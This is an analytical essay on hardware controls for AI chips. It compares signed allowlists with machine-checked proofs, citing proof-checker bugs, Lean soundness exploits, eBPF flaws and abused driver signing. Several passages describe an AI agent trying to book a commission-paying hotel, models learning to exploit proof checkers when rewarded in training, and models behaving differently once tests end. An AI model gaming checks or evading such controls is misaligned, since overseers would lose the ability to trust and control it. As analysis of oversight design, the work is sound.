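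They also use a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. Every computer has a finite number of states, so a true property has a proof in principle, but the proof may be far too long to write down. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, and in the worst case a proof might have to cover each one separately.

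The plan's proponents say its most controversial part is that the programs a compliant GPU admits will generally not be neural networks. Language models seem to them too messy inside to verify. A neural network would still do the learning, and AI tools would then rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code with a proof. Either the AI would write out its own knowledge, or a second AI would extract it using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally.

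Tegmark and Omohundro expect the rewritten code to run as fast as the network, because they think neural networks are better at learning but not at execution. Their evidence is thin. They cite a finding that older methods outperform neural networks at filling gaps in simple numerical data, which is a much easier task than writing English. They also concede that an AI might need roughly human-level intelligence before it could turn all its knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. No known project has rewritten a frontier language model in this way.

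In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro puts more weight on checking what an AI does, arguing that harm usually comes from a model's actions and not from merely running it. An AI would propose an action to a provable contract, with a proof that the action meets the contract's terms. The contract would carry out the action only if the proof passed. This would protect the software or hardware that the AI acts on, even if the AI ran on a chip that nobody controlled. But the contract would still need secure hardware or a blockchain, and it could not stop an AI from acting on systems that require no proofs.

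The essay also suggests handling very long proofs with zero-knowledge proof systems. These cryptographic methods let a producer compress a long proof into a short certificate and optionally keep the details of its program secret. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) presents a similar scheme as a cryptographic counterpart of proof-carrying code. A chip could check such a certificate quickly, but the check would depend on cryptographic assumptions that an ordinary proof doesn't need.

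In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) work out a detailed version for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In their main example, a travel agency's agent books a family's trip under a contract that caps spending at €2,000 and requires each hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. Before each booking, the agent must prove that the contract will still hold once the booking and any fees are counted. When it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, it cannot supply a valid proof, so the booking fails without the checker having to detect the agent's motive.

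### Which properties a chip could require today

Memory bounds are the property most tested on GPU programs. *ProofWright* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to help verify GPU kernels written by AI. On a set of basic tasks, the system proved that 74% of the kernels stayed within their memory and that their parallel threads did not interfere with one another. It took about three minutes per kernel on average.

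Production code is harder to prove safe. Chatterjee and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, ran a similar system on 740 implementations containing 1,370 kernels. It proved 11.4% of the implementations safe, reported possible bugs in 78.6% and reached no verdict on the rest. A chip that required this proof would have refused nearly nine in ten of the implementations as written. But when an AI system wrote kernels using the verifier's feedback, all 77 attempts produced a verified kernel, with 99% of the speed gain that the AI achieved without verification.

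Neither result means that a chip could do the checking now. The system that Chatterjee and colleagues used reads source code and relies on a large solver to find the argument. A chip would need a separate proof about the machine code it runs, in a form that a simple checker could test. The system also assumes that Nvidia's mathematical libraries are correct. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) points out that proving memory safety does not establish that a kernel gives the same numerical results as the reference program it replaces.

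The same method can handle limits on resources. The policy's designer adds a counter to the imaginary machine that goes up by one with each instruction and must never pass a limit. Suppose each pass of the slow loop takes four instructions, and starting and stopping take three more, so a run with n passes takes 4n + 3 instructions. If the chip guarantees that n is at most 1,000, the producer can prove that the program needs at most 4,003 instructions, which is below a limit of 5,000. Necula and Lee thought their framework could already express limits of this kind, but they had not yet tried them.

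A proof about one program cannot limit how often a user runs it or on how many chips. To cap the total computation in a training run, the chips would also need secure meters and a way to share their readings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists accurate timekeeping and secure communication between devices among the features a FlexHEG would need.

To make logging mandatory, the designer adds a marker that is off when the program starts. Writing a log entry turns it on, and sending data over the network turns it off. The policy allows the program to send data only while the marker is on, so the producer must prove that the program always writes a new log entry before each send. The policy also has to specify what the entry must contain, or a program could satisfy it by logging a blank line.

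No comparable proof exists that a large trained model is harmless. A proof that a model's kernels stay within their buffers holds whatever the weights are, so it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models. To prove a model harmless, the producer would need a formal definition of harm and a proof about what billions of weights do with every possible input. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the model as untrusted and checking only the actions it requests.

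## How large the checker is and how it fails

If a proof checker accepts a single false proof, the chip may end up running any program. In most logics every statement follows from a contradiction, so an attacker who gets "0 = 1" past the checker can then "prove" that a forbidden program meets its specification. A flaw in a signature check can do just as much damage. Both conditions therefore depend on the chip's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

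### What has to be correct inside the chip

A chip with a signed allowlist depends on its hash function, the arithmetic that verifies signatures, the parser (the code that reads a file's structure) and the boot code that starts the checks. The cryptographic code can be very short. TweetNaCl, a library from 2014, fits a hash function, a signature scheme and several other tools into 100 tweets.

The chip can also verify the signature before it interprets anything in the file, because a hash function treats the file as a plain string of bytes. If the designers keep to that order, the parser only reads programs that the authority has signed.

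A chip that requires proofs needs the same parts, because it must still confirm that its firmware, including the proof checker, is genuine. Four more things must be correct: the rules of the logic, the proof checker, the generator that turns a program into a verification condition, and a formal model of what each machine instruction does. The chip also has to parse programs and proofs from unknown sources.

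### Short checkers and long generators

Proof checkers can be short too. *Provably safe systems* cites a 300-line Python verifier for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. The verifier can check proofs in the set theory on which most mathematics rests. Necula wrote that a simple version of his checker's typing rules needed "only a couple of pages of code".

Proof assistants, which help people write formal proofs, usually leave the final check to a small core called the kernel (unrelated to the kernels that run on GPUs). John Harrison's HOL Light has a kernel of about 400 lines. The kernel of Lean, a newer assistant popular with AI companies, is larger because its logic is richer.

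The condition generator is much longer. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) puts the one built by the company Cedilla Systems at 23,000 lines of C. If the generator has a bug, the checker can work correctly and still accept a proof of the wrong formula. For example, if the generator overlooks one rarely used type of write instruction, the formula contains no condition for those writes. The producer then supplies a valid proof of that formula, and the chip runs a program that can write anywhere.

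Appel's solution was to remove the generator, which leaves the recipient with less to trust. His method describes in logic what each instruction does and gives a forbidden instruction no next state, much as Necula and Lee's imaginary processor stops at a forbidden access. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer proves this directly about the machine code, and must also prove the general facts about programs that the generator relied on without proof.

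In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) then tried to build the smallest useful checker of this kind, for programs on the Sparc processor. They used no library functions, since libraries often have bugs, and used the operating system only to read the input and to quit if the proof was invalid. They also accepted longer proofs in return for a simpler checker. But they added 55 lines of code for basic arithmetic, which saved what they called "literally millions of lines" of axioms.

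| Component | Lines of code | Includes a model of the processor? |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath verifier | About 300 | No |
| HOL Light kernel | About 400 | No |
| Necula's checker | A couple of pages | No |
| Appel and colleagues' checking program | 803 | No |
| The same program with its logic, machine model and safety rule | 2,668 | Yes |
| Lean's main kernel | Several thousand | No |
| Cedilla's condition generator | 23,000 | Yes, built into the code |
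| Whole trusted base of SpecialJ, a proof-carrying system for Java | 36,000 | Yes |

Ordinary Java systems of the time had trusted bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines. Appel and colleagues cite a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ would have 12 bugs and their own system about one. The rate comes from a different type of software, so these counts are only rough estimates.

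### Why a small kernel can have a large trusted base

Only 167 of the 2,668 lines check types and compare terms, which is the work of checking a proof. The parser takes 428 lines. The model of the Sparc processor takes 1,465, more than half the total, and an error in it can let an unsafe program through even if the proof-checking code has no bugs.

Suppose a toy processor has registers that hold numbers from 0 to 255, and the policy protects memory cells 0 to 99. A program writes to cell x + y, where x is at least 100. In ordinary arithmetic x + y is also at least 100, so the proof takes one line. But on this processor, 200 + 100 wraps around to 44, which is a protected cell. If the model of the processor omits the wraparound, the checker will correctly accept the proof, and the program can overwrite protected memory.

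Appel and colleagues did not model every Sparc instruction, and their safety rule treats any instruction missing from the model as illegal. This makes the checker refuse some safe programs but does not make it admit any unsafe ones. The designer of an AI chip could use the same rule.

The model would still be much harder to write for an AI chip. The Sparc model follows one instruction at a time, whereas a GPU runs thousands of threads whose reads and writes can interfere with one another. Nvidia documents PTX, an intermediate language for its GPUs, in detail, but publishes only brief descriptions of the machine instructions the chips execute. Nvidia could write a full model itself, but outsiders would find it difficult to check.

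Even a perfect model of the instructions leaves out some physical effects. In one, called Rowhammer, repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in the rows beside it, even though no instruction wrote to those rows. A flipped bit can alter a program after the chip has verified its signature or proof, so Rowhammer threatens both conditions.

### How signature checks have failed

Most failures of signature checks have come from the code around the mathematics. Three well-known cases involved different parts of the trusted base.

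In 2022, Oracle fixed a flaw in Java's code for verifying a common type of signature. The signature scheme was sound, but the code didn't check the range of the numbers in a signature, so anyone could make a signature that Java would accept for any file.

A parsing flaw in Android became public in 2013. The code that verified an application and the code that installed it could read the same package differently, so a phone might verify one version of a file and install another. Hashing the whole package as plain bytes would have prevented this, and Android later adopted a signature format that works this way.

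The third case involved the Nvidia Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. In 2018, researchers reported that a recovery mode in its boot code did not properly check the length of a request. An owner could use this to run unsigned code before the chip had checked any signatures. The boot code was in read-only memory, so neither Nvidia nor Nintendo could repair consoles already sold. Trying to prove that the boot code stayed within its buffers would have exposed the fault before manufacture, which is a good reason to verify boot code formally even on a chip that uses signatures.

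However, formal methods have not ended disputes about cryptographic code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified cryptography. A later post in the same series reports more bugs in Cryspen's code for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature standard. This is one side's account of an open dispute between the two firms, but a buyer of a "verified" signature check should ask which parts the proofs cover.

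### The Linux eBPF verifier

For years, Linux has automatically checked whether programs from untrusted users are safe. Its eBPF verifier normally receives no proof, so it has to find the argument for safety itself. The verifier's main source file has grown from about 2,000 lines in 2014 to more than 20,000.

The verifier follows the paths through a program and records the range of values that each register might hold. To save time, it skips a path if it has already approved a similar state at the same point. Both techniques have led it to approve programs it should have rejected. For example, if the verifier calculates that an index is at most 7 when it can reach 15, it will approve a write past the end of an eight-cell buffer.

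In 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul demonstrated an error of this type in the ranges for 32-bit values (CVE-2020-8835), which let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine. In 2023, Google's testing tool Buzzer found a flaw in how the verifier skips paths (CVE-2023-2163). Programs that exploited it could read and write the operating system's own memory.

Since version 5.16, released in January 2022, Linux has by default let only privileged users load eBPF programs. The developers said they made this change because of another type of failure, in which secret data leaks through instructions that the program's logic would never reach. This can happen because modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start running them early. Linux had added defences to the verifier, but the developers did not want to rely on them for every user and every processor.

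Linux now relies partly on trust in whoever loads the program. A proof requirement would lose that safeguard, since it is meant to accept programs from anyone. But a proof checker is given the proof and doesn't have to find it, so it can be far smaller than the eBPF verifier and should have fewer bugs of this kind. It would share the verifier's weakness to leaks through speculative execution, because a proof about memory addresses doesn't cover the instructions a processor runs speculatively.

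### False proofs in Lean

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a false statement. Most of the well-known assistants have had such bugs, and several in Lean became known within a few weeks in the summer of 2026.

Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug let hostile code make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if that code ran in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers recommend checking suspicious proofs with Comparator, which the bug did not affect. Comparator extracts the finished proof as inert data and checks it separately from the code that produced it.

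A more serious one followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar had produced the apparent disproof with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of nested definition. According to Lean's notes of 28 July, this bug worked even against Comparator.

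The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained why in a postmortem, which is excerpted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built to exploit both bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so only a version about a week old accepted the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

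Lean's notes of 10 August list these two bugs, three other soundness bugs and one possible one. Two of the five confirmed bugs affected users of Comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another false proof that Lean had marked as correct. The security firm found the cause while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. This time the fault was outside the kernel, in a routine that extracts part of a text string.

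Some of this would not carry over to an AI chip. Lean lets users run their own code while it builds a proof, which is useful to mathematicians but open to abuse by attackers. A chip would receive only the finished proof, as Comparator does, and could use a simpler logic with fewer special cases. Lean's nested definitions, for example, are convenient for mathematics but hardly needed to prove that a program stays inside its buffers.

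De Moura's team published a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after the report, but a checker on a chip would be harder to repair. If the checker is in read-only memory, the manufacturer cannot fix it. If it is in firmware, the manufacturer can send an update. The chip will then have to check a signature to confirm that the update is genuine, so it will still depend on somebody's signing key.

### Second checkers and verified checkers

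One way to guard against a faulty checker is to require a second one to agree. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists the main kernel and three alternatives, and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that none would catch alone. An AI chip could run two checkers and refuse any program that either one rejects. An error in one checker could then, at worst, make the chip wrongly refuse a program, unless the same proof could also exploit a flaw in the other.

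De Moura concludes in the postmortem that independent checking still works, because the false Collatz proof needed two separate bugs. That is fair, but it doesn't justify multiplying the checkers' error rates to estimate the risk from an attacker. If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand by accident, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same false proof only once in a million. That estimate doesn't cover an attacker who knows a flaw in each checker and can design one proof to pass both.

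Checkers may also be less independent than they look. One of the alternatives, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's main kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

The other option is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an effort to do this for Lean's logic, with a correctness proof for parts of the kernel. The work had already uncovered one soundness bug. However, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay prompted by the Collatz episode, notes that the project has not yet formalised nested definitions, where the July bug was. The proof therefore did not yet cover the faulty code.

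Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write, has a more complete guarantee. Its developers proved that every fact its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses. The theorem covers the kernel, the code around it and the compiler, so an error in compiling the source code cannot invalidate it. It assumes that the processor behaves as its model describes, that the operating system does not interfere, and that the logic is consistent. It does not show that a specification written in Candle means what its author intended, or that a model of a GPU is accurate.

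Another proof assistant, HOL4, checked the proof about Candle, so trusting Candle partly means trusting HOL4. The circularity is limited because HOL4 had to be right about only one theorem, while the checker on the chip has to be right about every proof that any attacker submits. People can also study that theorem for years and recheck it with other tools before a chip goes into production.

The software that a verified program runs on can still fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI-assisted test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used data compression tool. The test found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. For a library of this kind, the Lean presentation gives a theorem that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, if the data is within a set size.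 This is a strong guarantee for honest input, but it doesn't cover compressed files crafted by an attacker. A theorem about a chip's checker would have to cover hostile input too.

### AI systems that search for flaws

The Lean cases show that AI systems can now help find subtle faults in proof checkers, including flaws that experts had missed. They can presumably search parsers and boot code too, so both designs are exposed. As far as anyone knows, though, they cannot forge a signature under a sound modern scheme by searching harder. To defeat a signed allowlist, an AI therefore has to find a mistake in a small amount of code or steal the key.

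Requiring a proof gives an AI more opportunity to exploit the checker than requiring a signature does. A signature is short and has a fixed format, while a proof can run to megabytes and exercise many parts of the checker. The AI that writes a program may also write its proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. If developers reward it in training for every proof the checker accepts, it may learn to exploit the checker's flaws as well as to prove true statements. The essay on the Collatz episode raises this concern about companies that train models on Lean proofs. It says it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the soundness bugs it reported to Lean's developers, or whether models found some of them by cheating in training.

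Max and Thomas, who wrote the essay and give only their first names, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof of some significant result will pass Comparator within a year and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max expects that one will. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but thinks experienced Lean users will spot such a proof sooner, because they can inspect it in many ways and attempts to hide something tend to look suspicious.

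Thomas's argument is less reassuring for a chip. Nobody reads the proofs that arrive at thousands of AI chips, and a program may have finished its work before an expert looks at its proof. A chip could keep each proof for later inspection, which would help identify the flaw, but the chip would already have admitted a program it should have rejected.

Defenders can use the same AI systems, and can use them first. A manufacturer can spend months searching a checker of a few thousand lines for flaws before it fixes the design, and can use AI to help prove the checker correct. This favours small checkers, whether the chip requires a signature or a proof. Old chips will become riskier over time, because attackers will be able to search their checkers with better models and nobody can change the code.

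A signed allowlist needs a smaller checker than machine-checked proofs do, because the chip needs no formal logic, condition generator or model of the instruction set. But the authority's reviewers make the harder judgement, whether the program is fit to run, outside the chip. They and their tools can make mistakes, and the size of the checker on the chip doesn't reflect that risk.

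## Mistaken approvals and incomplete specifications

A harmful program can satisfy either condition even if nobody steals a key and the checker has no bugs. A reviewer can be wrong or deceived, and a specification, or the formal model behind it, can leave out the harm. Both problems appeared in web browsers in 1996 and 1997, when two rival technologies let web pages send programs to their readers.

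### ActiveX and Java applets

Microsoft's ActiveX controls were small programs that Internet Explorer downloaded from a web page and ran with full access to the user's computer. Publishers could sign their controls using Authenticode, and by default the browser refused unsigned ones. Sun Microsystems' Java applets needed no signature. The browser checked an applet's code before running it in a "sandbox" that kept it away from most of the computer.

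Neither Authenticode nor Java's applet checker exactly matches the conditions proposed for AI chips. Authenticode was the weakest form of the trusted publisher model, because a certificate identified the publisher but nobody had to review the program. Java's checker had to check that an applet was safe without being given a proof.

In June 1996 Fred McLain, a programmer from the Seattle area, published a control called Exploder, which waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and switched off the computer. By late August he had signed it with a VeriSign certificate. Microsoft responded in *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) that a signature identifies the publisher and reveals tampering, but does not rule out bugs or malice. The scheme had worked on those terms, since the signature identified McLain as Exploder's publisher.

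VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate after several weeks of argument, the first time it had done so without the holder's permission, according to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*. Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check for revoked certificates, so its users could still run Exploder until they installed version 3.0.1. Supporters of ActiveX considered the damage contained. Critics replied that McLain had been open about what his program did, and that a criminal would have planted a virus quietly.

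The critics had the better argument. *Securing Java*, a book by Gary McGraw and Edward Felten, points out that a user who trusts the wrong ActiveX control once may lose everything, because the control can change the security settings to allow later attacks. A program with that much access could also delete evidence of the attacker's identity.

An honest publisher can also sign a dangerous program. Hopwood (1997), in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, examined a signed control called IntraApp, which let users start programs by clicking icons on a company's internal web pages. The web page supplied the list of programs, so an attacker could put the control on a public page with a harmless-looking icon that ran the attacker's own program. IntraApp had no bug, and a demonstration version was in Microsoft's online gallery for months. A reviewer for an AI chip could make the same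 mistake by approving a training program that is safe on the data its developer had in mind but dangerous on other data.

One well-known ActiveX attack would not work on a chip that enforces an allowlist. In early 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, showed on television a control that made the finance program Quicken transfer money out of a user's account. The control was unsigned (Wingfield, 1997, *ActiveX used as hacking tool*) and relied on users clicking past a warning. The chip would not give users that choice.

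With Java, the problem was instead that neither of the two browsers studied in *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) had a formally defined security policy, so it was unclear what a secure browser was supposed to prevent. For example, applets could use up all the processor time or memory. Sun considered such attacks a low priority, and they were hard to prevent because legitimate applets may also need a lot of both.

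Even a clear rule could rest on a false assumption. Browsers allowed an applet to connect only to the server it came from. To enforce this, the browser looked up the numerical addresses of that server and of the machine the applet tried to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address. But an attacker could run the name server that answered the second lookup and have it return the victim's address together with the attacker's own. The lists then always overlapped, and the applet could attack machines behind a company's firewall. The browser compared the lists correctly, but its designers had wrongly assumed that name servers return accurate addresses.

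Hopwood concluded that neither Java nor ActiveX would be secure even without bugs, but that ActiveX had the more serious problem because its controls either ran with full permissions or did not run at all. A flawed Java applet was still inside a sandbox, and Sun and Netscape could patch the address rule for every applet at once. An AI chip that checks a program's signature and then runs it unconfined would repeat the ActiveX design.

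### Malicious drivers with Microsoft's signature

Authenticode's certificates identified publishers, but Microsoft signs drivers itself. Drivers are programs that operate a computer's hardware and run at a very low level of Windows. Since 2016, recent 64-bit Windows machines with secure boot switched on have loaded only drivers with a valid signature.

Microsoft's *Investigating and Mitigating Malicious Drivers* (June 2021) describes a developer who submitted malicious drivers for certification. The drivers disguised players' locations in online games in China. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had obtained its signing certificate. It suspended the developer's account and promised to refine its checks on partners and submissions. In October 2021 the security company Bitdefender disclosed FiveSys, which stole gamers' login details. Trend Micro's *Hunting for a New Stealthy Universal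 Rootkit Loader* lists FiveSys as another abuse of Microsoft's certification programme.

Microsoft (2022) reported in December that several developer accounts had abused the programme to obtain certified drivers for use in attacks, and that it had suspended those accounts. The following April, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Microsoft was still signing malware (Goldman, 2023, *Attackers Continue to Leverage Signed Microsoft Drivers*).

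A larger batch came to light that July. *Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling* (Brandt, 2023) reports that the security firm Sophos had found 133 malicious drivers, 100 of them signed by Microsoft. Of those 100, 68 disabled security software and 32 were rootkits, which hide on a computer and run in the background. To get a signature, a developer had to register with Microsoft and hold a certificate from an outside authority that had verified the company's identity. Both requirements concerned the developer's identity rather than the driver's behaviour. Exclusive Networks' *I Solemnly Swear My Driver Is Up to No Good* describes how attackers abused this division of labour between Microsoft and the outside authority.

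The attackers also seem to have targeted the review process by building one driver and running it through packers, tools that conceal a program's contents, to produce dozens of variants for submission. If a reviewer catches 99% of harmful programs and judges each one independently, the chance that at least one of 50 variants gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Real judgements aren't independent, since a reviewer who recognises one variant may recognise them all, but unlimited resubmission still gives attackers many chances.

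In 2026 Microsoft announced that Windows would stop trusting drivers signed under an older scheme, starting with that April's update. By default, current versions now load only drivers that have passed Microsoft's own certification programme, plus a list of reputable older ones. This closes one route for malicious drivers, but the 100 drivers in Sophos's batch had passed the certification programme, which Windows still trusts.

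These cases show that a large, experienced company can repeatedly approve harmful programs even when its signing keys stay secure. We can't calculate an error rate from them, because the reports don't include the number of legitimate drivers Microsoft signed in the same years. An authority for AI chips could review a few very large training runs much more closely, but it would probably do no better than Microsoft if it had to approve thousands of small jobs a week.

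### Proofs about a model and harm in the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. But in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's website, they say they are not asking for a proof of safety first. A proof describes an AI in a mathematical model of the world, and the real AI may behave differently if the model is wrong. Their example is the Rowhammer effect described earlier. They add that even if certainty were possible, it would probably not be worth it.

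Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the objection in more detail. Engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

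Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless to people would require an accurate simulation of the human body over years. In 2022, a leading research team simulated 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also considers such proofs far beyond present science. He supports formally verified software, but not as a replacement for other work on AI safety.

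One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that it attacks a claim its opponents had not made. Those opponents had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating a body. In his own replies in the debate, Omohundro similarly says he wants engineers to design systems that people can verify, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. He thinks coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and he would start with machine-readable versions of existing rules, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

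Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that engineering models rest on those laws. Other participants doubted how far this helps. Engineers use different approximations for each problem and choose them using measurements. Knowing the equations for every particle in a body does not let anyone calculate what a new virus will do to it.

In reply, Tegmark points to progress in turning neural networks into ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that extracted an addition procedure from a trained network, rewrote it in Python and proved it correct for all numbers. He calls this a toy example, and writing the specification was not a problem because everyone agrees what correct addition is. He also proposes making it illegal to build human-level AI without at least a numerical limit on its risk, by analogy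 with the rules for medicines. Such a limit would still require a definition of the harm being measured.

### A memory bound and "does no harm"

Take a narrow property, the rule from earlier that a program c may write only to cells 0 to 99. For every input x:

Writes(c, x) ⊆ {0, 1, …, 99}

The chip's designers can define every term. Writes(c, x), the set of cells the program writes to, depends only on the program, the input and the processor. The physical chip may still depart from its model, as with Rowhammer, but engineers can test for that and add safety margins. Omohundro's reply holds here. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is still true, but it leaves only a small gap between the model and the chip, and a human reviewer would have to trust the same hardware.

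Now take the broad property that a program does no harm. For every input x and every state of the world w:

not Harm(Run(c, x, w))

The definition of Run would have to predict what people do after they read the program's output, and the definition of Harm would have to cover every injury that they or anyone else might suffer as a result. Nobody can write either definition, so there is no theorem to prove, however good AI systems become at finding proofs.

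A specification can instead list particular harms, but programmers can evade such a list. For example, if the specification forbids a program to output the DNA sequence ATTACG, the program can print GCATTA and tell the user to read it backwards. The proof of compliance would be valid because the program follows the rule as written, even though it defeats the rule's purpose. The people writing the specification could also ban reversed sequences, codes, fragments and near copies, but they would have to think of each one. Banning all output would prevent this kind of evasion, but it would also block every useful program.

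Coarse rules fall between these cases. A chip could require proof that a program sends data only to its owner's server, but not that the data will never trigger an unknown fault in another company's database, because the specification would have to describe that database, including the fault. Rules of the first kind restrict the means available to a program. They are useful when those means are scarce, as a very large amount of computation is, but a program that obeys them can still serve a harmful purpose.

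### What a human reviewer can judge

Two companies might submit identical code, one to train a model that designs medicines and the other to train one that designs toxins. A reviewer can ask each company what it is doing and check whether the answer fits the training data, but no current specification can be written to test whether an applicant's explanation is believable. The reviewer can also consider the applicant's history, compare the job with past cases and refuse something that nobody has thought to prohibit. If someone submits a packed driver, she can ask why, since most legitimate drivers aren't packed.

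This ability depends on the reviewer having the time and authority to use it, and the driver cases give little reason to assume that she does. Reviewers can also be deceived. Dean and colleagues noted that an applet could hide the source of an attack by delaying it until the user was looking at a different page. A program that waits eight days before attacking would pass a week of testing. Neither a reviewer nor a proof checker can read a trained model's billions of weights, so the reviewer has to rely on tests, and the model may behave differently once they are over.

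At narrow properties people do worse than proofs, and they could easily miss an error like the one in the fast loop described earlier.

If a reviewer wrongly approves a program, the chip admits only that program, whereas a gap in a specification makes the chip admit every program that the gap fails to exclude. Because the specification is public, attackers can spend as long as they like looking for gaps. Honest researchers can look for them too, but they may never see the code that a reviewer approved.

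### Correcting a mistake

An authority that discovers a mistaken approval can withdraw it without affecting its other approvals, but this can be slow. Sophos reported its batch of drivers to Microsoft on 9 February 2023. Microsoft had antivirus detections in place by 2 March but didn't revoke the signatures until its July update, five months after the report. Microsoft (2023) also warned that finding drivers installed before March would require offline scans. If an authority has approved a publisher rather than a single program, revoking that approval also stops the publisher's harmless programs.

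A proof requirement gives nobody an approval to withdraw. The chip could refuse the harmful program's hash, but its author could add one pointless instruction, adjust the proof and submit a file with a new hash. On an allowlist the altered file would lack a signature. Under a proof requirement, a lasting correction has to change the specification. (Who may change it is a question of its own.)

Suppose the rule's authors find that cells 50 to 99 need protection, and tighten the limit from 0–99 to 0–49. Every program the chips have admitted now needs a proof of the new rule:

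- A program that writes only to cells 0 to 9 already satisfies it. If its old proof established the range 0 to 9, the producer adds one step, which software could do automatically.
- A program may in fact stay below cell 50 although its old proof showed only that it stayed below 100. Somebody has to find a new argument.
- The earlier example, which divides a number by 100 and writes to the cell given by the remainder, breaks the new rule. Its programmer has to change the code, perhaps by dividing by 50, and then prove the new version.

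Loosening a specification takes much less work. If the old rule implies the new one, a single proof of that implication covers every program already admitted.

There appear to be no published measurements of how much work it takes to re-prove a large collection of programs after a rule changes. ProofWright took an average of three minutes per AI-written GPU kernel, so a rough estimate for 10,000 kernels is 500 hours, which could be cut to an afternoon by splitting the work across many machines. But ProofWright succeeded on only 74% of its kernels. Programmers would have to deal with the other 2,600, and with more if the property were subtler than memory safety.

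Until programs have been proved against a corrected specification, chips must either refuse them, which stops legitimate work, or accept their old proofs for a time, which leaves the gap in the old specification open. An authority can usually avoid this choice when it only has to withdraw one mistaken approval. Neither correcting a specification nor withdrawing an approval recovers a model that someone has already trained and copied.

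### What the developer has to disclose

To judge a program's purpose, a reviewer has to see much of it. A frontier AI company would therefore have to show an outsider its training code, settings and perhaps data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Holding this material would make the reviewing organisation an attractive target for thieves. The organisation could examine it on an isolated machine, but its staff would still learn from what they read.

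When the owner's chip checks a proof, the program and its proof can stay on the owner's machine, and no one else needs to see them. IFP includes local checking in its proposed design so that a developer need not send weights or training data to anyone. This protects the developer's secrets, but outsiders have to trust that the owner has not tampered with the chip.

A zero-knowledge proof removes some of that dependence. It lets someone convince a distant party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. He puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. A friend who can see colours tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test. Someone who was guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million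 attempts. After enough correct answers, the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

For a program, the developer would publish a hash h and prove this statement:

There is a program c with a proof p such that H(c) = h and Check(Spec, c, p) is true.

The regulator learns that the program with hash h meets the specification, but sees neither the program nor the proof. The chip still has to confirm that the file it runs has that hash. The method works only for statements in a formal language, so it can prove a memory bound without revealing the code, but it cannot help a reviewer decide whether a project's purpose is acceptable.

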